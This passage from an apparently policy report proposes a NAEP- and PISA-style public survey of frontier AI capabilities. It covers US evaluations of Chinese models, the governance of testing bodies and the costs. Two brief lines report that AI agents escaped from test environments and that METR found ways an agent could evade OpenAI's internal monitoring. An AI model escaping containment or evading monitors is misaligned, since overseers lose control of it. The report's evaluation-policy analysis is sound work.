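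A test of the systems that state agencies buy would come closer to NAEP. Two states might use the same model to answer questions about food stamps but get different results because one has connected it to the current rules and the other relies on what the model learned in training. If the first system got 90 percent of 400 questions right and the second 75 percent, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The agencies could also act on the result, whereas a state could do little about the capabilities of frontier models in general.

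States have different rules, so the right answer in one may be wrong in another. The test could include common questions about federal requirements, which would allow comparisons, and separate questions about each state's own rules. The federal government has begun something similar for its own purchases. NIST lists an agreement under which its AI center will help the General Services Administration evaluate AI at the procurement stage for USAi, a platform for federal agencies. State officials might not want to join if a bad score would embarrass them, so a voluntary trial like NAEP's in 1990 would be a sensible start.

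State laws offer another possible comparison. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report on new models at release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has similar aims but generally allows 72 hours to report an incident.

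Comparing California's reports with New York's would reveal little about AI, because the same companies would be describing the same models to both states. If New York received more incident reports, the most likely reason would be that the states' definitions or deadlines differ. The laws also may not last in their present form. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so preemption depends on Congress and the courts.

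The reports would be more useful for comparing developers. Each developer decides how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards, much as each state decides what counts as proficient. A common test could show how far those thresholds differ. Suppose one developer judges that a model scoring 35 percent on the government's hacking tasks is below its danger threshold and that its next model, at 50 percent, is above it. If another developer's threshold lies between 62 and 70 percent, that developer tolerates more capability before it acts, even if both call the threshold "high risk".

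With so few models, the method gives a range for each threshold instead of a single score, and it fails if a developer has no model on one side of the threshold. Testers would have to run the same tasks on every model, which would require the developers' cooperation or a legal duty. Still, this is probably the best use of NAEP's state comparisons for AI, and it would survive preemption if a federal law required similar reports.

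### PISA as a model for countries

A national government cannot order other countries to take its test, so PISA relies on governments that choose to join, help decide what it covers and share the cost. In 2022, about 690,000 pupils from 81 countries and economies took part. Each government runs the test at home under common rules, while the OECD's contractors check the samples and translations. The OECD can flag or leave out results that fall short of its standards.

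Participants can still improve their results somewhat by choosing which regions to enter. In 2018 China entered only Beijing, Shanghai and the provinces of Jiangsu and Zhejiang, which are richer than most of the country, and came first in reading, mathematics and science. The OECD labelled the result with the names of the four places, but many readers took it as the score for the whole country.

In an AI version, a country's score would presumably be that of its best model, and a government might enter that model only in the subjects where it did well. A published framework and a rule that every participant takes the whole test would prevent this. Sharing the questions would be harder. PISA shares its questions with dozens of governments, but few governments would share realistic hacking tasks with a rival. A shared test could cover mathematics, science, office work and languages, but probably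 not dangerous capabilities.

An international comparison of frontier AI would also have very few participants, mainly the United States and China, whereas every PISA participant has 15-year-olds to test. Other countries could write questions and check the results, and they would have less reason to favour either side.

### How the United States tests Chinese models

The most detailed official comparisons currently come from the United States, one of the two competitors. Its agency CAISSI, which published them under its old name, CAISI, has evaluated a series of Chinese models since September 2025. It does not need permission because the developers release the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

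For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the model from a public website and ran it on cloud servers they controlled. The developer, Z.ai, could not see the questions, refuse the test or substitute a special version. Staff used Z.ai's recommended settings and first reproduced its published scores on two benchmarks to make sure they had set the model up properly. They also used Z.ai's instructions for the mathematics tests, because scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without them.

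The American models in the comparison were closed, so CAISI had to reach them through online services. For the capability tests, it used versions with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot get. A Chinese institute would find it hard to test the American models in the same way, since it cannot download them and both OpenAI and Anthropic bar customers in China.

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields. These are some of the results, in percent except for the last row:

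| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of three tests) | 98 | 94 | 96 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles, semi-private) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

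The overall score comes from a simple form of item response theory in which questions differ in difficulty but all separate stronger models from weaker ones equally well. A lead of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points over DeepSeek's model multiplies them by about 14. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it 93 percent of the time. CAISI compared DeepSeek's score with those of earlier American models and estimated that DeepSeek was about eight months behind.

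DeepSeek's own report had suggested a lag of about two months. An audit test should reveal this kind of discrepancy. One possible reason for it is that DeepSeek tuned its model to the public software test, where the model trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points, compared with 34 on the private one. But the private test, in which models must rewrite programs in other languages, may require different skills. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it did not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

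The eight-month figure also depends on CAISI's choice to weight the five fields equally. The models scored almost the same in mathematics, partly because the tests had become too easy to separate them, so a framework with more mathematics and less hacking would have shown a smaller gap.

GLM-5.2 did somewhat better in July 2026. CAISI found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

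The method works less well when the weights are not yet available. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 a few days before its planned open-weight release, but the way the model was hosted limited them to a few tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks about exploiting flaws in a browser component, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 only 21 percent on the same benchmark two weeks earlier, so small differences between the reports mean little. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

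Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. Moonshot has since released the weights under a licence that permits modification, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so other testers who can afford the hardware can repeat the work. At one byte each, the model's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill the memory of about 20 of the H200 chips that CAISI has used for other models.

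A week before the joint results, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's ranking of text answers. Both findings may be right, because users can like a model's answers as much as a rival's even when the model is much worse at breaking into networks.

### When one competitor judges another

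Chinese developers have good reason to distrust a test run by the American government. The White House's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST describes the center as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the first DeepSeek evaluation showed that "American AI dominates". The joint assessment of Kimi K3 also gave an average score of 76.2 percent for the top American models without naming them (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

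The scores look sound. Anyone can rerun the public benchmarks because the weights are open, so a large error would be easy to expose. Britain's institute separately reached a similar estimate of GLM-5.2's lag in hacking, although Britain is an American ally and works closely with the center. Outsiders cannot check PortBench because its questions are secret.

Selective publication is a more realistic danger than false scores. In an August 2026 letter to Lutnick, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been stopped from publishing some assessments and no longer released its findings on censorship in Chinese models. A government could mislead people by publishing only the evaluations that suited it, even if every score was accurate. A test schedule set in advance, like the one NAEP's board adopts, would make a missing result obvious.

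China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. That does not necessarily contradict a lag of several months. DeepSeek's model was 2 points behind GPT-5.5 on CAISI's three mathematics tests but 33 points behind on the puzzles, so each country can cite a benchmark that supports its account.

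Neither figure explains the gap. The House committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. A capability test cannot confirm or refute this claim, just as Koretz could not tell from NAEP scores why one state outscored another.

### Testing together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest equivalent for AI models to the organisation that runs PISA. Its founding members in 2024 included the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not China. In one joint exercise led by Singapore, members used more than 6,000 translated prompts to test the safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Mandarin. Both the safeguards and the automatic marking were more reliable in some languages than in others. A country working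 alone would have struggled to find this out, because it would have lacked speakers to check the translations and answers.

These exercises have mainly tested methods. Two models are too few for an international comparison, and the network has not produced regular trend data. According to NIST, the network has published a list of key practices and open questions. This list could become the common rules that a PISA for AI would need.

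The OECD's AI Capability Indicators rate AI as a whole and don't score individual countries or developers. The first edition placed AI at level 2 or 3 out of 5 on every scale. Governments that would never share their test questions could still agree to report results using these levels. But the levels are broad, so one country's best model could be a year behind another's and still be placed at the same level.

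Open-weight models could also link tests from different countries, even rivals, more precisely, just as they could link one year's questions to the next. American and Chinese testers could each run the same 20 open-weight models on their own secret tests and publish the scores. If a typical model got 60 percent on the American test and 75 percent on the Chinese one, its odds of success would be twice as high on the Chinese test. A closed American model that scored 80 percent on the American test would then be expected to score about 89 percent on the Chinese one. Neither government would have to reveal a question or gain access to the other's closed models.

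Comparing two countries' scores would work only if their tests measured roughly the same thing. In 2026, China began building a state-led safety benchmark that covers problems such as data leaks and false statements (Chen, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, 2026). CAICT, a government research body, has run another since 2024 with help from a Chinese industry alliance (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, 2026). Analysts could not sensibly put a score for avoiding data leaks on the same scale as a score for hacking. Mathematics and programming would be easier to start with, because testers in both countries can agree on what counts as a right answer.

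## Who runs the test, with what powers and at what cost

An independent board decides what NAEP tests and when to publish the results. A similar board would suit an AI survey, but it would need more protection, because an administration can cut the staff and contracts a board depends on without changing the board itself. The board would also need a legal right to test unreleased models, a right no American agency has. The survey would probably cost much less than NAEP because models are cheap to test. Most of the money would go on questions and experts.

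### How NAEP divides the work

The Governing Board has 25 voting members. The U.S. Code fixes the number of seats for each group, such as three for classroom teachers and two for current or former governors, who must come from different parties. The Secretary of Education appoints the members, but must fill each vacancy from six nominees put forward by organisations that represent the relevant group. Terms last up to four years and are staggered, so a new secretary cannot replace the whole board at once.

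The board selects the subjects, sets the achievement levels and has the final say on every item. It also manages the first release of each report, and nobody may release the data before then. By law, the board does this work independently of the Secretary and the rest of the Education Department, so a secretary who disliked the results would have no say in when they came out.

NCES carries out the survey, mostly through contractors. ETS, a nonprofit testing organisation, writes the questions and builds the software that pupils use. The research firm Westat selects the sample and gives the test, according to The Hechinger Report. The National Academies counted only 32 federal employees who worked mainly on NAEP, 20 at NCES and 12 at the board.

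### Why states take part

NAEP is formally voluntary, so schools can decline, parents can withdraw their children, and pupils can skip questions. But states must take part in its main state tests to receive Title I, a federal grant worth about $18 billion a year, and no state has given up the money to avoid a test. Districts that receive the money must also agree to take part if NAEP selects them.

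NAEP also tries to limit the burden on schools. In the 1990s schools had to supply their own staff to give the state tests, but when Congress made those tests a condition of funding, NAEP began sending paid staff. This raised the cost but gave schools one less reason to complain. An AI survey could similarly pay for the computing time it uses and require little help from a developer's engineers.

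### What the 2025 cuts showed

In early 2025 the Trump administration cut the Education Department's staff and contracts. The Hechinger Report found that only two people who had worked on NAEP remained after the mass layoffs in March, and only one of them had experience managing contractors. She was also responsible for all the other federal education statistics contracts, and had at most ten minutes a week for each contractor.

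The department stopped paying the expert panel that studies whether NAEP measures what it should, and cancelled that year's long-term trend test for 17-year-olds. When money for writing questions ran out at the end of March, ETS told the employees who oversee that work to take leave. The administration's cost-cutting office reportedly asked for a 75 percent cut to NAEP's contracts, then for 50 percent.

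Laying off most of the staff saved very little. In fiscal 2021, NCES spent $2.5 million on salaries for its NAEP staff, or 1.4 percent of the program's cost. If those figures still roughly applied, cutting the staff from 20 to two saved a little over $2 million a year and left two people in charge of contracts worth about $165 million.

The administration did all this without overruling the board, which could still decide what NAEP should test. But the department paid the contractors and employed the people who supervised them, so the board's independence protected the test's content better than its operation.

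The wording of the law also seems to have mattered. The law requires reading and mathematics tests in grades 4 and 8 every two years, and those remained scheduled. It requires the long-term trend test to continue at ages 9, 13 and 17 but doesn't specify how often, and the department cancelled the test for 17-year-olds. A legislature that wants an AI survey every year should write that schedule into the law.

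NAEP survived, and by May 2026 its board was adding state tests. It had influential supporters, including William Bennett and Lamar Alexander, two Republican former education secretaries who publicly urged the administration to keep it. A new AI survey would have no such supporters and no 50-year record, so it would need stronger legal protection from the start.

### How the United States tests AI

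CAISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a closed model. It depends on voluntary agreements with companies, starting with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, with more added in May 2026. The terms of these agreements are hard to check because the center has removed documents about them, according to press reports that Khanna cited in August.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate process for models that might be good at hacking. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the Treasury and the security agencies to develop a classified benchmark and a threshold score. A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides. A model that meets it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the developer can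 give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to help protect power companies, banks and other critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners, not the public, get the model, so officials might see it months before ordinary customers do. But the order rules out mandatory licensing or approval. Some people in the discussions had wanted compulsory testing, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), but David Sacks, a White House adviser, secured a voluntary system and a shorter testing window.

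This process is voluntary for developers. A developer that would rather not know the result need not ask for it, and one whose model falls below the threshold has no reason to provide access. The government will therefore learn most about models that are already worrying, from companies willing to cooperate. It could not draw a reliable trend from those results, even for its own use. The benchmark also covers only hacking.

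The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out another problem with the NSA's role. The agency's director has authority over both the standard and the decision about which models meet it, and no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. The paper proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centers have secure buildings and take no money from developers, but they depend on the government for most of their work, so they would be better at finding technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

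### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline, weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House discussed the unpublished document with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others.

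Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from anonymous sources. Those quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) say it covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, the government would keep each model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

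Testing open models before release would be especially valuable, because nobody can take back a model's weights once the developer has released them. Leaving these models out is partly understandable, since anyone can download and test them after release.

On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four government bodies, including the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Treasury, under the Freedom of Information Act. It sought the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the process, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reported that it also asked for an injunction to stop the agencies from withholding unclassified records.

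The two sides reached an agreement in September. But the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Who the testing center answers to

CAISI has had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then. The board that oversees NAEP could lose its chair in the same way and still keep its majority, but CAISI has one director and no board, so it lacks that protection.

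The White House has also become more involved in the center's work. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cited two former officials as saying the White House had asked center officials to report to it informally. The story also said the center had stopped publishing its research.

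Critics quoted in the story fear that officials might alter or soften findings to please the industry. Others hope that the connection will bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, but people will find even honest figures hard to trust if they come from a survey that reports to the White House.

On 24 November NIST issued the center's draft guide to measuring uplift, which is how much access to AI improves people's performance at a task, and invited comments until 22 February. The claim that the center no longer publishes research therefore needs some qualification. Most likely, it has stopped publishing findings about particular models but still publishes advice on how to test them. The equivalent for NAEP would be to release its technical manuals but not its scores.

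It is also unclear when the center stopped publishing its findings. In late June, *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the center to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Yet the center published an assessment of GLM-5.2 that it completed on 8 July (CAISI, 2026), and its joint results with UK AISI on Kimi K3 came out later that month. Perhaps the instruction applied only to American models at first, or officials made exceptions for Chinese ones.

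### Britain, the European Union and assessors inside companies

Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model either. Companies give it access voluntarily, and it has tested 30 or more models, which suggests that a skilled, well-funded team can learn a great deal this way. But a company can withdraw access without penalty, which gives the testers a reason not to offend it. The institute needs no permission to test open-weight models. Before Kimi K3's weights were released, for example, it said it would run its usual tests on the model once they were available.

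Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider for refusing access as well as for breaking the substantive rules.

These powers are designed for enforcement. The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model when a company's documents are not enough to show whether it is complying, or when the Commission is investigating a serious risk. Using them to test every developer each quarter for a trend line would stretch that purpose. Developers would also treat any test by the Commission as high-stakes, because the Commission could fine them.

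It is also uncertain whether the Commission's powers cover models that are not yet on the market. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission may be unable to examine some of the most capable models until a developer releases them commercially.

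Two developers have voluntarily given outside evaluators access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from the evaluator METR access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

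| Arrangement | Can the tested party refuse? | Who controls publication? |
|---|---|---|
| NAEP, main state tests | Only by giving up Title I money | The Governing Board |
| US framework of August 2026 | Yes | The government, which has not published the framework |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes, unless the model has open weights | The institute, which keeps some results private |
| European Commission | Not without risking a fine | The Commission, within confidentiality rules |
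| METR at Anthropic | Yes, Anthropic invited the assessors | METR, with narrow redactions by Anthropic |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Yes, OpenAI invited the assessors | The assessors, with redactions and requested delays |

Outside assessors can publish unwelcome findings. In October METR reported several ways an agent could evade the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents, after a three-week test with deep access. Assessors inside a company may also see models that a government's list would miss. But each company chooses its assessors and sets their terms, so readers cannot easily compare METR's findings at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. If developers agreed, the assessors could give the government's test to internal models, and their reports would then include results from the same test.

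### What to keep secret

Secrecy keeps test questions about hacking away from attackers and stops developers from aiming just below a known threshold. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) acknowledges that some of the secrecy around the federal benchmark may be unavoidable. In a voluntary system, secrecy also encourages developers to take part. If all six developers would join a confidential test but only three would join a public one, officials would learn more from the confidential test.

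The argument about cooperation would not apply if participation were legally required. It also justifies keeping only the results secret, but the August framework also hides the rules. A developer that was not invited to the White House meetings cannot tell whether its next model would qualify, and allied governments do not know whether they could be trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) seeks a court order for the rules' prompt disclosure. The government could publish them without revealing any test questions, and could reasonably remove details of where it stores the models.

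Publishing results also has practical benefits. Budd, a Republican senator, argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the center's work on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. He accepted that the NSA should test models too, and asked that the center be free to publish as much as possible. It would be sensible for the NSA to keep its hacking tests while a statistical body publishes results on general capabilities.

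The public currently learns little from official testing of AI models. Officials test closed American models in secret, and the center that used to publish results on Chinese open-weight models has apparently stopped doing so.

A government could decide in advance to publish the list of participants and the rules for delaying a report, along with the results. If officials removed anything from a report, they would state in it how much they had removed and on what legal grounds, so readers could at least see that something was missing.

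### Designing a board for AI

Like NAEP's board, an AI board could reserve seats for the groups that have to agree on the framework and for measurement specialists. Professional bodies would nominate candidates. Developers could send non-voting advisers, and voting members would have to sell any shares in AI companies. These rules would exclude many of the best-informed people, but the staff can do the technical work, and the board needs only enough technical knowledge to question them.

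Even with staggered terms, a president could appoint all 25 members within four years if each term lasted four years. Eight-year terms would reduce that to about half. Long terms would be risky in a field that changes so quickly, so the board would need to bring in newer experts as advisers. It should also have its own budget and sign its own contracts, because the 2025 cuts reached NAEP through the department's budget and staff.

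Making the test a condition of federal contracts is the closest equivalent of Title I, but it would be much weaker. Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year, $400 million of it from federal contracts. Refusing the test would cost it 1 percent of its revenue, which it might accept if it expected an embarrassing result. Since a single refusal among six developers could spoil the survey, Congress would do better to require access by law. The law could penalise a developer for refusing the test and forbid any penalty for its score. NAEP already works this way for states, which can lose federal money for refusing to take part but not for low scores.

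An AI survey would need different rules from NAEP's on who may see the questions. States can review NAEP's test materials, and members of the public can ask to inspect the questions in a secure room. If an AI survey allowed public inspection, a developer could send someone to memorize the questions. Instead, a small committee of board members with no ties to developers could approve the questions, along with reviewers who hold security clearances. The body running the survey could let the public inspect questions after retiring them, except for the dangerous ones.

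The board should also control the release date, as NAEP's does. Developers could have a week or two to point out factual errors and trade secrets, but not to ask for a delay because the results were bad for business. Security officials might need longer if a report revealed an unfixed flaw. Researchers who find flaws in software often give its maker 90 days before they publish, and the law could set a similar limit. After that, the report would come out unless the board voted to extend the delay and gave a public reason.

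### What it would cost

NAEP costs more than $190 million a year, according to The Hechinger Report. The National Academies put the total for fiscal 2021 at about $175 million, or $438 for each pupil tested. Colorado budgeted about $23 for each test in its own program, though that figure omits some costs. NAEP pays for more elaborate questions and sends its own staff into thousands of schools.

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about a nineteenth of NAEP's budget and an eighth of the British institute's. CAISI and the British institute both do much more than run a survey, so neither budget shows how much money an AI survey would need.

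Running the models would be a small part of the cost. Toloka reported a cost of $7.22 a task for an expensive model. At that rate, giving six models 500 questions each would cost about $22,000, and four rounds a year would cost about $87,000. Long tasks would cost more. If a model used 50 million tokens per attempt, at an average price of $5 per million, each attempt would cost $250. A round in which six models each attempted 50 long tasks twice would cost $150,000, and four rounds would cost $600,000.

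Writing the questions would cost far more than getting answers to them. If experts paid $150 an hour spent 20 hours writing and checking each short question, a survey that used 2,000 new ones a year would spend $6 million on them. Adding 200 new long tasks a year, at $20,000 each, would cost $4 million. Marking the long tasks would cost another $2.2 million if two experts spent three hours each on every answer. Sixty staff at $250,000 each, including benefits, would cost $15 million, and secure computers perhaps $5 million.

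| Function | NAEP, fiscal 2021 | AI survey, rough estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Writing questions | $16.3 million (9%) | $10 million (30%) |
| Giving the test | $50.2 million (29%) | $0.7 million (2%) |
| Marking (for NAEP, also dissemination) | $8.3 million (5%) | $2.2 million (7%) |
| Staff, software, analysis and other support | $100.4 million (57%) | $20 million (61%) |
| Total | $175.2 million | $33 million |

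The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions about questions and staff. The total would rise to $45 million if each short question took 60 hours instead of 20, but to only $39 million if running the models cost ten times as much. The separate test for dangerous capabilities would need its own budget to pay for more secure buildings and experts with security clearances.

Hiring may be harder than finding the money. The law lets NAEP's board employ up to six technical staff outside the normal federal pay scales, for terms of up to three years. An AI survey would need dozens of such positions, because developers compete for the same people and pay them far more. The survey could use contractors, as NAEP does, but it would have to bar them from selling training data to developers and pay them enough to make up for the lost business.
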